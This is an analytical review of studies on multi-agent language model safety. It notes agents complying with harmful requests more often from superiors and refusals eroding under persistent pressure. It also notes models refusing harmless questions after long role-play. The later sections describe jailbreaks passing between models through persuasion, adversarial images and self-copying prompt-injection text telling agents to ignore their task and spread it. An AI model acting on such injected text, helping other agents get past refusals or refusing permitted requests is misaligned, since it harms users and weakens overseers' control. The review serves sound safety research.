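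One agent, the requester, then asked the other for something from Do-Not-Answer, a dataset of requests that a model should refuse. The requests range in seriousness, with a dirty joke among the mild ones. The requester was the superior in one condition and the subordinate in the other, and the right response was to refuse in both. GPT-5 labelled each conversation as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance, and the researchers combined the last two labels.

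The first two columns of figures below show how often the other agent complied. The last two show the same rates when the system prompt included a definition of harmful compliance and an instruction to avoid it.

| Model | Subordinate asks | Superior asks | Subordinate asks, with instruction | Superior asks, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.0% | 9.0% | 5.3% | 6.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.1% | 11.5% | 6.0% | 8.2% |
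| Phi-3 Medium | 6.4% | 8.7% | 5.0% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.8% | 7.9% | 4.8% | 6.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.1% | 9.8% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5 | 5.2% | 7.4% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

All six models complied more often with a superior, by 2.0 to 3.7 points. Superiors were also more persuasive in a separate test, in which one agent argued for a position that the other initially doubted. GPT-5 gave way in 18.2% of these conversations with a superior and 15.7% of those with a subordinate. The corresponding rates for Qwen were 30.9% and 25.0%.

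The instruction almost eliminated compliance in the two GPT models, but reduced it by only between a sixth and a little over a quarter in the open models. It seems to have worked as a general reminder to refuse, since GPT-5 also almost stopped complying with subordinates. Without the instruction, GPT-5 complied about 1.4 times as often with superiors as with subordinates. With it, the ratio was about 1.5, although that figure rests on very few cases. A developer may not care why compliance fell, because a model that refuses everyone is safe whether or not it has stopped deferring to rank. An instruction to show a high degree of harmful compliance didn't raise the rates.

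Vijjini and colleagues also measured compliance after 5, 10 and 15 turns. GPT-5's compliance fell slightly, from 7.6% to 7.3% to 7.1% when a superior asked and from 5.4% to 5.1% to 5.0% when a subordinate did. The gap between superiors and subordinates hardly changed. It was 2.2 points after 5 turns and 2.1 after 15, and in Llama 3.1 8B it stayed at 2.0. Rank therefore appears to have influenced compliance throughout the conversation, although Vijjini and colleagues conclude that status has the most influence in the first few exchanges.

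### Can the judge detect a gap this small?

A gap of 2 to 4 points is small compared with the judge's error rate. Three people checked 150 of the judge's compliance labels and agreed with them 80% of the time according to the paper's text, or 83% according to its results table. (The paper seems to have swapped the compliance and persuasion figures in one of the two places.) The sample came from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and a Gemma model that isn't among the six. It included no GPT conversations, so nobody has checked the labels behind the figures for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. GPT-5 also judged its own conversations.

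The gap can still be meaningful with an error rate of 17% to 20%. If the judge makes the same mistakes in both conditions, a real difference will usually look smaller than it is. The mistakes would create a false gap only if they depended on who was asking, which is quite possible here. A sous chef will probably refuse the head chef more politely than the head chef would refuse the sous chef, apologising more and perhaps offering to help in some other way. A judge could easily mistake some of these refusals for partial compliance.

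Most of the gap comes from partial compliance. At the first measurement, GPT-5 complied fully in 2.0% of conversations with a requesting superior and 1.4% with a requesting subordinate, a difference of 0.6 points. Partial compliance, the hardest label to apply, accounted for the other 1.6 points. When people had to choose among all three labels, their agreement with the judge fell to 68%. Full compliance followed the same pattern in every model, so the effect of rank may well be real, but the unambiguous part, the difference in full compliance, is at most about one percentage point.

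The paper's figures also differ from table to table. In the main results, Qwen 2.5 7B complies with 11.5% of requests from superiors and 8.1% of those from subordinates, a gap of 3.4 points. In a comparison of small and large models, its rates are 7.3% and 5.5%, a gap of 1.8 points. For Llama 3.1 70B, the gap is 2.1 points in the main results and 1.1 in the comparison. These differences weaken the paper's conclusion that rank has less effect on larger models. Llama 3.1 8B has a gap of 2.0 points, so the larger Llama has a smaller gap only if the comparison's figures are used. GPT-4.1, which is probably far larger than most of the other models, has the largest gap.

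An experiment would also need about 1,900 independent conversations in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 7.4% and 5.2%. Using the same requests in both conditions would reduce that number, by an amount that depends on how much compliance varies from request to request.

The best evidence for an effect is that the gap has the same sign in all six models. If rank made no difference, that would happen only about once in 32 times. The models shared the same requests, personas and judge, so agreement by chance is more likely than that figure suggests. It seems likely that agents defer slightly to superiors, but the exact size of the effect is unknown.

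### Where deference might come from

Vijjini told Science News (*AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*) that the models are copying the dynamics of real conversations in their training text. This is plausible, and there is some evidence that models respond to rank in other ways. High-ranking agents running on GPT-4.1 used "I" and similar words less often than low-ranking ones (1.7% of all words against 2.3%) and "we" more often (3.7% against 2.9%), as leaders do in studies of human groups. But Qwen 2.5 7B showed no such difference and still had one of the largest gaps in compliance. If the pronoun pattern and the compliance gap both come from imitating people, a model can evidently pick up one without the other.

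Vijjini and colleagues support the same explanation by comparing models after training on example answers and again after further training on people's preferences between answers. The gaps hardly differed, so they infer that deference comes mainly from the original training text and the conversation itself. However, at both stages the models had already been trained on example answers, which typically show an assistant doing what someone asks, so deference could also have come from those.

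More recent reasoning models also respond to social pressure. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) found across 126,000 conversations that classic principles of persuasion raised compliance in Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The study did not vary the rank of two agents, but its result makes it less likely that deference is only a weakness of older models.

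There is also a simpler explanation that doesn't involve deference. The principal answers when the teacher asks, and vice versa, so the two conditions differ in who responds as well as in who asks. An agent playing a principal may refuse more often than one playing a teacher, whoever makes the request, because principals are responsible for enforcing rules. Simulating unsafe requests between two teachers and between two principals would test this. The researchers already simulated such pairs to study how agents adapt to each other's style, so the same method would work here.

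### A design that separates order, rank, persona and model

Neither experiment can isolate the effect of speaking first. In the rank study, the requester always spoke first, whatever its rank. Keeping the order fixed prevents it from distorting the comparison between superiors and subordinates, but leaves no other order to compare it with. In the prison experiment, the guard had the higher rank and always spoke first, so the effects of rank and speaking order can't be separated.

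Suppose that 30% of the guards' messages and 10% of the prisoners' messages are toxic. The 20-point difference could come entirely from rank or entirely from speaking first, or rank could add 30 points while speaking first removes 10. More conversations of the same kind would not show which explanation is right. The guards and prisoners also had different goals and differently worded personalities, and either could account for part of the difference.

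A crossed design varies each factor independently of the others. For toxicity, it could look like this:

| Factor | Settings | Number of combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of the agent that speaks first | higher, equal or lower | 3 |
| Persona of each agent | neutral or hostile | 4 |
| Model behind each agent | A or B | 4 |

This makes 48 set-ups. With 20 scenarios in each, the experiment would need 960 conversations, less than half as many as the first prison study. One agent speaks first in every conversation, so all 960 can be used to estimate the effect of speaking order. Half of the set-ups are self-play and half are mixed-play, so comparing them would show whether a model behaves differently with a copy of itself.

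For each speaker, one could then estimate

toxic share = average + order + own rank + own persona + partner's persona + own model + partner's model,

along with terms for combinations that might matter, such as a superior who also speaks first. The effect of the partner's persona is the most relevant one for safety, because it measures how far abuse spreads. The rank term would show whether superiors are more abusive than subordinates with identical instructions.

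The hostile persona should have the same wording for both ranks, or the comparison will repeat the problem of the merciless guard and the strategic prisoner. Both agents should write the same number of messages. The opening message should be analysed separately, because it is the only one written without a partner's message to answer. Some scenarios should take place in a prison and others in an office or a kitchen, to show whether rank has the same effect outside a setting known for abuse.

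A test of compliance needs a slightly different procedure, because if the requester always speaks first, the effect of opening the conversation will again be mixed up with the effect of making the request. Each agent could instead send one harmless message in the first round, with the request always coming in the second, so that either agent can open. The sample would also have to be much larger, with 1,900 conversations for each of the three rank relations, or 5,700 in total. Again, fewer might be enough if repeating the same requests in every condition makes the comparison more precise. People should check the judge's labels separately for superiors, equals and subordinates, and for every model.

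A much smaller experiment could already test the prison result. Campedelli and colleagues have published their software, which lets users choose the roles, personalities and method for deciding who speaks next. Letting the prisoner open half the conversations and adding the four missing personality combinations should require little new code. If the blank guards became milder when the prisoner spoke first, speaking order would explain some of their abuse. If they were just as abusive, researchers could then put two prisoners of equal rank in the same cell and see whether the abuse disappeared.

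## What happens to safe behaviour as the conversation grows longer?

A long conversation can change an agent in at least three ways. The agent may drop its assigned role, its style and opinions may move towards its partner's, or it may start to grant requests it refused at the beginning. Only the loss of refusals is a safety failure in itself. The changes can also have opposite effects on safety, since an agent that stops playing a villain may become safer. The effect of length is hard to isolate, because a longer conversation usually contains more pressure from the partner and reaches a later stage of the task.

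### Losing the role

Shekkizhar and colleagues measured role mirroring, in which an agent speaks or acts like its partner. They paired 22 versions of a customer's agent with three of a seller's, making 66 pairings, and had them negotiate over cars, hotel rooms and business supplies. GPT-4o read each finished conversation and identified the first message that showed mirroring. Its judgments matched people's in 91.1% of 150 conversations.

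The rates depended heavily on the model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the customer, 64% to 73% of conversations contained role mirroring, compared with 2% to 10% for GPT-5. GPT-4o's rate was 58% in car sales but only 17% in supply deals. Neither larger size nor reasoning reduced role mirroring much. Llama 3.1 8B's rate was 11.5%, lower than that of many larger models. Models that reasoned before answering averaged 32.8%, compared with 37.7% for the others, and extra reasoning effort made no difference. Explicit instructions to represent only the customer's interests helped some models a little, but not Gemini 2.5 Flash.

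An ordinary measure of success, such as whether a conversation ended in a deal, would not reveal these failures. About 93% of all the conversations ended in a deal, and the rates above are based only on those.

Role mirroring began at turn 7.6 on average, and Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that it arises as the conversation grows longer. Their timing data support this better than the echo study's data support its similar claim, because a constant risk at each turn could explain when the first toxic reply came in that study. The conversations with role mirroring lasted 9.6 turns on average, so a constant risk would have put the average start near turn 5. However, the agents also close the deal in the later turns, and a customer's agent that sums up a booking can easily slip into the language of hotel staff, however many turns came before. Delaying the close of the deal in some conversations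 would test whether the mirroring depends on length or on closing the deal. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 don't fit the pattern, since their rare lapses came around turns 3 and 4.

The most effective remedy was a structured reply, in which each agent had to state its role in one field and write its message in another. The software passed only the message to the partner. With this format, the rate in GPT and Claude Sonnet models fell to about 9%. That figure isn't comparable with the overall averages because it excludes the Gemini 2.5 models, which didn't support tools and structured replies together. The researchers also tried reminding agents of their identity every few turns, but this disrupted the conversation.

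In a consultation between a doctor and a patient, most models kept their roles better than in the negotiations. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that the doctor's clear authority helps. Llama 3.1 8B was an exception, losing its role at a rate of 30%, well above its average in the negotiations.

Role loss was far more common in some of the older models that Campedelli and colleagues used in the prison experiment. A conversation counted as a failure if an agent wrote its partner's lines or took over its partner's role. This happened in 90.5% of conversations with Mistral 7B and 72.75% with Mixtral, compared with 13.25% for Llama 3 and 1.5% for Command R. Every conversation had the same planned length, so length can't explain the differences between models. The failure counts also combine role switching with a simpler inability to take turns.

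Mistral-7B had little trouble staying hostile in the echo study. A model may therefore be able to keep up a tone even when it can't keep track of a role with a goal, a setting and rules about who speaks. An experiment that checks only whether the hostile agent is still hostile could miss that the agent has lost track of the rest of its role.

### Back to the assistant

A model that loses its role doesn't always take on its partner's. In *Persistent Personas?*, seven models, including Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, played eight fictional characters for more than 100 rounds. The characters included the vampire Lestat and HAL 9000, the computer from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The models replied to a fixed list of messages, which were interview questions about the character in one version and everyday requests from real users, such as for a shortbread recipe, in the other.

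The fixed list makes it possible to separate the effect of conversation length from the effect of the partner, which can't be done in the many studies of fading personas that let two models talk to each other. At ten points in each conversation, the researchers added a test question to the history so far and recorded the answer. They did the same with models that had no persona.

The characters faded in both versions, and faded more with the everyday requests. The answers grew more like those of the ordinary assistant rather than becoming erratic. By the end, 41% fewer word patterns distinguished a character's answers from the assistant's. Larger models kept their characters better, though even the largest partly lost them.

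When a customer's agent starts to talk like hotel staff, it may be mirroring its partner's role or returning to its usual role as an assistant. These are hard to tell apart because a hotel agent is polite, well informed and eager to serve, so it resembles an assistant much more than a customer does. A return to the assistant's role would also explain why customers lost their roles more often than sellers. Pairing a customer with another customer could separate the two explanations, because a model returning to the assistant's role would then stop resembling its partner.

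A long conversation should weaken a hostile persona if agents mainly return to being assistants, but if they mainly copy their partners, an assistant talking to an abusive agent could gradually become hostile too. The low rate of toxic replies from assistants in the echo study fits the first possibility better, though those conversations lasted no more than 12 rounds.

### Growing alike

Two agents can also become more alike while both keep their roles. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one agent in favour and the other against. They report seven models in the abstract but list ten in the methods section, including GPT-4.1 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1. They asked whether a model's conversations with itself tend to reach the same ending, which they call an attractor,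 and whether a different partner moves the model away from it.

To compare the endings, they converted each message into a list of 384 numbers that reflects its content and style, and subtracted the average for the topic. These numbers give the message a position in a 384-dimensional space. Let s_A and s_B be the positions of the final messages of models A and B in self-play, and let m be the position of A's final message after a debate with B. The partner's pull on A is then

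α = (m − s_A) · (s_B − s_A) / |s_B − s_A|².

A value of 0 means that A has not moved towards B's usual ending along the line between them, and 1 means that it has moved all the way. The average was 0.67 for GPT-4.1 nano and 0.27 for Claude Haiku. Ko and Geiping conclude that GPT-4.1 nano is easily influenced, while Claude Haiku resists influence and shifts its partners towards its own style.

These averages are weaker evidence than they seem, because unrelated points in a space with so many dimensions often lie about equally far apart. If s_A, s_B and m were three such points, they would form an equilateral triangle, and α would be 0.5 without any influence from the partner. The sideways movement, away from the line between s_A and s_B, would be 0.87 of the distance between them, which is within the range of the reported averages (0.73 to 0.89). Chance could also produce some of the differences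 between models, because a model with more varied endings would tend to have a higher α.

A similar problem affects the score that Ko and Geiping use to show that each model has its own region. They divide the average squared distance between two models' endings by the spread of one model's endings, and treat a result above 1 as a sign of separation. But the formula always gives at least 1, and it would give 2 if the two models had exactly the same set of endings. Four of the eight reported scores are below 2. Repeated runs did return to similar regions, which is better evidence that the endings are characteristic of the model.

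There is also better evidence that models influence their partners. The final messages of two models in the same debate were on average 23.6% closer together than their final messages in self-play, though some of this is expected because both messages deal with the same arguments. A judge model's ratings of conversational traits are more convincing. Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, and its partners did so more with Haiku than in self-play. Partners of GPT-4o mini became more flattering.

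Opinions followed no single pattern. After each turn, the agents filled in a questionnaire about their position. When two copies of a model talked without assigned sides, their opinions settled at a level typical of that model rather than growing steadily more extreme. In debates between different models, Gemini, GPT and Qwen agents tended to move towards neutral positions, while Grok agents stayed strongly supportive.

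The study doesn't measure harm. Negativity is probably the closest of the eight traits to toxicity, but a civil argument can be very negative. The results matter for safety mainly because they raise doubts about self-play tests. If a partner can change how often a model flatters or comments on the conversation, these tests may not predict how the model will behave with a different partner.

### Two copies of Claude

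The best-known example of convergence comes from conversations between two copies of a Claude model with no task to complete. Anthropic described these conversations in May 2025 in the system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's abilities and safety. The two copies typically began by discussing consciousness, then thanked each other profusely, and ended in spiritual language, emojis or silence. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. According to Ko and Geiping, more than 90% of the conversations followed this course.

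A possible explanation is a feedback loop. The writer Scott Alexander suggests that a slight tendency, in this case to be kind and helpful, becomes stronger as each copy responds to the other. *Claude Finds God*, an Asterisk interview about these experiments, discusses his proposal. Anthropic, as quoted by Nautilus, describes the result as unexpected and says it did not train for it.

Later models have ended such conversations differently. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a third-party summary of a section of Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that about 55% of Mythos Preview's conversations ended in a coherent but circular discussion of being unable to stop. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended up exchanging emojis in about 57% to 66% of conversations, and Opus 4.1 reached the blissful state in 32%. These figures are second-hand, but they suggest that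 the typical ending can change considerably from one version to the next.

None of these endings is obviously harmful. Anthropic discussed them under model welfare in 2025, and the 2026 card places them among general impressions of the model. The feedback loop would be more worrying if it could strengthen hostility as it apparently strengthened kindness, but there is little sign of that so far. In the simulated Reddit threads, hostility had weakened by the fourth message, and the debating models didn't become steadily more extreme. However, neither experiment gave two agents a slight hostile tendency and let them talk for a long time.

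Long conversations can also lead to harm less directly, through changes in the assistant persona. Lu and colleagues, whose work Ko and Geiping summarise, found that models drift away from this persona along the Assistant Axis during long conversations, especially when the subject is the model itself or the user is vulnerable. Their other experiments linked greater distance from the persona to more frequent harmful answers. Two copies of Claude discussing their own consciousness might therefore become easier to misuse, but these conversations can't confirm it, because neither copy has instructions to ask for anything harmful.

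Letting the agents stop the conversation seems to prevent the strangest endings. Nautilus reports that when the copies of Claude could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, typically before they reached the spiritual stage. Developers could easily give agents this option, which would also leave less time for other kinds of drift.

### Refusals under persistent pressure

A model can become much less likely to refuse a harmful request when another agent keeps pressing it. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) tested three open models with two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one for information about building a weapon. A copy of each model played the user and was told to keep pursuing the request. Llama Guard 4 labelled each assistant reply as safe or unsafe.

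Salmani and Lewis ran short and long versions of the experiment. In the short version, each speaker wrote two alternative messages at every step, so a single run branched into 2,048 conversations by the assistant's sixth reply. They did ten of these runs for each model and request. The long conversations continued to the 51st reply. They didn't branch these, because the number of branches doubles with each message, and instead ran 2,500 conversations for each model and request.

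| Model | Request | Safe at 1st reply | Safe at 6th reply | Safe at 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapon | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Weapon | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Weapon | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The paper numbers every message, starting with the opening request as 0, so the sixth reply is at depth 11 and the 51st is at depth 101. In a chart of a single Llama run, about 45% of replies at depth 11 were safe, close to the ten-run average of 43% in the table.

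These rates are for individual replies, so having more chances to fail can't by itself explain the decline. The share of safe replies fell by 39 to 57 percentage points over the first six replies and by only 16 to 23 points over the next 45. If every attempt by the user had the same chance of permanently ending the assistant's resistance, then given the early decline, fewer than 1% of replies would still have been safe at the 51st. At least 15% were. Some conversations must therefore have been more resistant than others, or some assistants became safe again after an unsafe reply, but the averages don't show which.

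The general decline is too large for even considerable measurement error to explain away, but the exact rates are less certain. The two requests tested can't represent all harmful requests. Each first-reply rate in the short experiment is based on only 20 replies, two from each of ten runs. Salmani and Lewis also acknowledge that another judge might classify some replies differently, particularly those involving medical information or partial compliance, and that a hostile conversation may influence a classifier that reads all of it.

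Late in the long conversations, Llama Guard labelled around half or more of the user's messages as safe, yet the assistant's replies kept getting less safe. Salmani and Lewis infer that the assistant was responding to the conversation history as well as the latest message. They add that a message that looks safe can still serve a harmful goal.

The speakers may also have begun to lose their roles. Models trained as assistants play users poorly, and here the user and the assistant ran on the same model. If they partly swapped roles, some of the assistant's unsafe messages could be harmful requests instead of harmful answers. A safety classifier might flag either, which would make role loss look like a loss of refusals. Other researchers can't count role switches in the transcripts to check how often this happened, because Salmani and Lewis have withheld the full conversations to prevent misuse.

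### Length or pressure?

The persona experiment produced the opposite trend. Models with personas refused more unsafe questions as the conversation went on. The questions came from XSTest, which also includes harmless questions that resemble unsafe ones. The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the opposite trends.

| | *Persistent Personas?* | Salmani and Lewis |
|---|---|---|
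| Who plays the user | A fixed list of messages | A copy of the tested model |
| What the user does | Asks harmless questions | Keeps pursuing one harmful request |
| When the unsafe request comes | Once, after the conversation so far | At the start, with continued pressure |
| The tested model's role | A fictional character | An assistant |
| Replies before the last test | More than 100 | 50 |
| Change over time | More refusals | Fewer safe replies |

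Refusals rose in the longer conversations, so length alone can't explain both results. The rise doesn't show that length makes models safer, because the personas had made the models more willing to answer unsafe questions, and refusals returned towards their usual level as the personas faded. If a long harmless conversation also weakens refusals, that effect must have been smaller than the effect of the fading persona. In the study of rank, GPT-5 likewise became no more compliant between turns 5 and 15.

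Persistent pressure is therefore a more likely cause than length of the decline that Salmani and Lewis found, although they don't claim to have separated the two. The comparison is indirect because the studies used different models, requests and judges. The rise in refusals wasn't always an improvement. XSTest's unsafe questions include one about what kind of drug crack is, though many people would consider a factual answer harmless. After the interviews about their characters, the models also refused harmless questions more often. Gemma 3 27B, for example, was willing at the start to help stage a massacre for a TV show but declined after 102 rounds.

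Pressure may work partly through the assistant's own earlier replies. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the earlier turns changed whether a model complied with the same final request, and that an earlier refusal made compliance less likely. This suggests that software that shortens long conversations should keep the refusals.

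At least 85% of the first replies in Salmani and Lewis's experiment were safe, and many were presumably refusals, so most conversations should have started with some protection. Safety may still decline because continued requests weaken that protection, or because one partial concession outweighs several refusals. Replacing the first concession with a refusal and continuing the conversation from there would help distinguish these explanations.

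A direct test of length would give the same model the same harmful request in three kinds of conversation. In the first, the user would make the request once, after either five or fifty harmless rounds. In the second, the user would repeat it in every round. In the third, the user would repeat it the same number of times, but with harmless rounds in between. If the model refused the single request as often after fifty rounds as after five, length alone would not be the problem. Comparing the second and third conversations would show whether harmless rounds between attempts help the model recover. The user's messages should come from a fixed script so that the user stays in role throughout.

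## Can a jailbreak pass from one model to another?

In the experiments on persistent pressure, one copy of a model was instructed to press a second copy for harmful information, and it often got some. These experiments didn't test whether a jailbroken model can jailbreak another, because the first copy was only following its instructions and the second had no other agent to talk to. In a larger group, the second copy might have gone on to weaken another agent.

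Researchers use "transfer" in several senses. In much of the security literature, a jailbreak transfers when an input that works on one model also works on another. Two models can share a weakness like this without ever exchanging a message. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI*, list limited transfer to strongly aligned models among the common weaknesses of automated attacks on chat interfaces. Transfer can also mean persuasion, in which one model talks another out of refusing, or contagion, in which a compromised agent writes messages that compromise the agents reading them, and those agents do the same to others. Contagion matters most for groups of agents because it is the only kind of transfer that lets an attacker compromise a whole population by reaching one member.

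### Models that talk other models out of refusing

In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) told four reasoning models (which work through a problem in writing before they answer) to get nine other models to comply with 70 harmful requests. Each conversation lasted ten turns. Three judge models rated the replies for harm from 0 to 5, and only a 5, meaning detailed guidance that a layperson could follow, counted as a success.

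The overall success rate of 97.14% means that 68 of the 70 requests succeeded in at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target. The rates for individual models are also fractions of 70, so they seem to be calculated the same way. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded with 90% of the requests against at least one target, Grok 3 Mini with 87%, Gemini 2.5 Flash with 71% and Qwen3 235B with 13%. Among the targets, DeepSeek-V3 was jailbroken by at least one attacker on 90% of the requests, GPT-4o on 61%, o4-mini on 34% and Claude Sonnet 4 on 3%. The chance that a particular model jailbreaks another in a single conversation is lower than most of these figures suggest.

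When the researchers sent the requests directly to the targets, no model gave a fully harmful answer to more than 4.3% of them. The conversations clearly made a difference, but each had ten chances to succeed, while a direct request had only one. Repeating the direct request ten times would show how much of the difference came from persuasion. Qwen3 did poorly as an attacker largely because it tended to reveal its tactics, which let the targets block the attempt. It also often dropped the attacker role and began to protect its target from the jailbreak.

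Newer models still differ widely in how well they resist. *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs* (2026) had models coax each other into writing essays against the scientific consensus, for example in favour of creationism. Such an essay had appeared in 6% of conversations after one turn, 22% after two and 26% after three, and the next two turns added only about 2 points. By the fifth turn, Claude Opus had written one in 51% of its conversations, Qwen3.5-397B in 24% and Grok 4.20 in 11%. A Claude model was the most permissive target in this study, although one had been the most resistant in the 2025 study. The two studies used different models and requests, and a contrarian essay is much less dangerous than the instructions that Hagendorff and colleagues asked for, so a model's resistance to one kind of request may be weak evidence of its resistance to another.

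The effect of one agent's persuasion on another depends on the sender as well as the receiver. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) estimates this effect for many pairs of models. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the receiver, it was close to zero or slightly negative for all five senders. With Gemma 4 31B as the receiver, it ranged from 0.01 with Sonnet as the sender to 0.67 with Gemini 3.1.

All these persuaders had instructions to persuade. For a jailbreak to spread by itself, the model that gives in must also start to influence other models.

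### Spread as an epidemic

Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Smith*, described this kind of spread with the mathematics of infectious disease. In their model, software pairs up all the agents at random in every round. One agent in each pair asks a question and the other answers. An agent is a carrier if its memory contains the harmful input, which in their experiments was an image. Two probabilities determine what happens next:

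- the infection rate β is the chance that a carrier asking a question infects a clean partner (the answering agent can't infect the one that asks);
- the recovery rate γ is the chance that a carrier loses the infection during a round.

If cₜ is the share of carriers at the start of round t, then in a large population

cₜ₊₁ = (1 − γ)cₜ + βcₜ(1 − cₜ)/2.

The first term is the share of agents that were carriers and haven't recovered, and the second is the share that have just become carriers. In a random pair, the chance that the questioner is a carrier and its partner is clean is cₜ(1 − cₜ), and β is the chance that the infection then passes. This term is divided by 2 because there are half as many pairs as agents.

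While carriers are rare, 1 − cₜ is close to 1, so each round multiplies their share by about 1 − γ + β/2. The infection can grow only if this factor is above 1, so β must be greater than 2γ. If β is 2γ or less, the infection dies out, however many agents carry it at the start. Otherwise it grows until new infections and recoveries balance, which happens at c = 1 − 2γ/β, found by setting cₜ₊₁ equal to cₜ.

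The same condition is easier to understand in terms of how many agents each carrier infects. A carrier stays infected for 1/γ rounds on average. While nearly all other agents are clean, it infects β/2 agents per round, or about β/(2γ) in total. Epidemiologists call this total the basic reproduction number, and an infection dies out if the number is 1 or less.

Suppose that β is 0.8 and that 1% of agents are carriers at the start. With a recovery rate of 0.1, each early carrier infects four others, and the infection should settle at 1 − 0.2/0.8, or 75% of agents. With a recovery rate of 0.5, each carrier infects only 0.8 others. Applying the recursion round by round gives these shares:

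| Round | Carriers if γ = 0.1 | Carriers if γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 12% | 0.3% |
| 20 | 59% | 0.1% |
| 30 | 74% | less than 0.1% |

The infection passes equally easily in both columns, and only the speed of recovery differs. A defence can therefore work even if it doesn't stop any agents from catching the infection, as long as it cures them fast enough.

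Population size has little effect on how many rounds a jailbreak needs to spread. Gu and colleagues calculate that if every contact infects and no agent recovers, reaching a billion agents takes only about 14 rounds more than reaching a million. That figure comes from a continuous approximation of a round-by-round recursion. In the recursion, the share of carriers grows by a factor of 1.5 in each early round, so a thousandfold larger population adds about 17 rounds.

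### What the simulations did

The agents in *Agent Smith* ran on LLaVA-1.5 and, in some tests, InstructBLIP, two open models from 2023 that accept images and text. Each agent had a short text history and an album of up to ten images. The researchers altered an image in advance so that agents would tend to choose it from their albums and respond to it with a fixed harmful text. When an agent with this image asked another agent a question, it sent the image too, and the other agent added it to its own album.

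In populations of 256 agents that started with one carrier, successful versions of the image had caused an average of 17% to 23% of the agents to produce the harmful text by round 8, 88% to 94% by round 16 and nearly all by round 24. Under stricter limits on how much the image could be altered, some infections grew slowly, collapsed or never took off. In these failures, the image kept spreading but the agents that carried it stopped reproducing the harmful text exactly, so counting harmful messages would have missed most of the carriers.

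The paper's best-known result is a simulation in which nearly all of a million agents became infected within 27 to 31 rounds. To save computing time, the researchers put the image in the albums of 1,024 agents at the start, although the paper's title and opening chart suggest that a single infected agent was enough. Even under ideal conditions, starting from one agent would have added about 17 rounds.

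Agents in these simulations recovered because their albums work as queues, so new images eventually pushed out the harmful one, not because a model recognised its mistake. In one set of tests, cutting the album from ten images to two slowed the infection without stopping it, reducing the share of agents producing the harmful text in round 16 from 78% to 54%.

Gu and colleagues also tested a population in which half of the agents ran on LLaVA and half on InstructBLIP, and nearly all of them became infected. They had designed the image using both models, so this doesn't show that an infection can spread to a model its designer had no access to. Such an image would be harder to prepare for the closed models that many current agents run on. The random pairing is also unrealistic, because real teams have fixed channels. The LessWrong post *architecture matters for multi agent security* reports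 that the same model can go from refusing a task to complying with it when only the arrangement of the agents changes.

An image file also has the advantage of reaching each new agent as an exact copy, whereas agents usually rephrase the messages they read. When agents in the simulated Reddit threads described earlier could read only the message they were answering, each hostile message led to fewer than one new hostile message on average, and hostility nearly disappeared within four messages. Gu and colleagues also tried a written instruction to spread harmful content, and it infected no agents.

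### An infection made of text

Text can spread too, at least among more capable models. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) tested GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo with text that told each agent to ignore its task, do something harmful and pass the text on. This is a form of prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document or message take control of a model. Mia and colleagues count a prompt injection as a jailbreak only if it gets past a safety policy, so diverting an agent to another permitted task doesn't qualify. Lee and Tiwari's tests included scams, malicious links and the theft of personal data, which would usually qualify.

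The first tests used teams that worked as a pipeline. One agent read a contaminated email, PDF or web page, and the others refined its output. Text that copied itself usually spread further than text that didn't. The self-copying text's success rate was about 20% lower when each agent received only part of the earlier messages than when all agents shared the full history, because a single agent that failed to pass the text on could stop it from spreading. When agents received only part of the earlier messages, text that didn't copy itself rarely got past the second agent.

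Attacks succeeded more often with GPT-4o than with the older GPT-3.5. Lee and Tiwari nevertheless describe GPT-4o as better at resisting, because it ignored the malicious text in 66% of cases, compared with 9% for GPT-3.5. These percentages come from an analysis of why attacks failed, so they seem to be shares of failed attacks, not of all attacks. If so, they show that attacks on GPT-3.5 usually failed because it botched the task, but they do not show that GPT-4o was safer. An infection spreads only if the infected models are competent enough to pass it on, so a more capable model can spread it more effectively.

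The researchers also simulated small towns of 10 to 50 agents, all running on GPT-4o, that talked in random pairs and could recall three memories at a time. They infected one agent by replacing its instructions. The number of infected agents then followed the S-shaped curve of the epidemic model. Infecting every agent took an average of 4.7 turns in the town of 10 and about 10.7 in the town of 50. Lee and Tiwari note that larger towns needed fewer turns per inhabitant and conclude that the infection spreads more efficiently there. But in an epidemic the time needed grows much more slowly than the population, so turns per inhabitant would fall even if the infection were no more efficient.

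As with the image albums, the survival of these outbreaks depended largely on what the software let agents remember. An agent passed the text on only if it recalled the text in a later conversation, and the model itself rated how important each memory was. When the text included nothing to influence those ratings, the number of infected agents soon fell to zero.

Lee and Tiwari tested a simple defence that marks messages that come from other agents, because these often arrive under the same label as a person's. Neither the mark nor any of the other defences they tried was enough by itself, but combining the mark with the others greatly reduced the spread.

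### Collective loss of control

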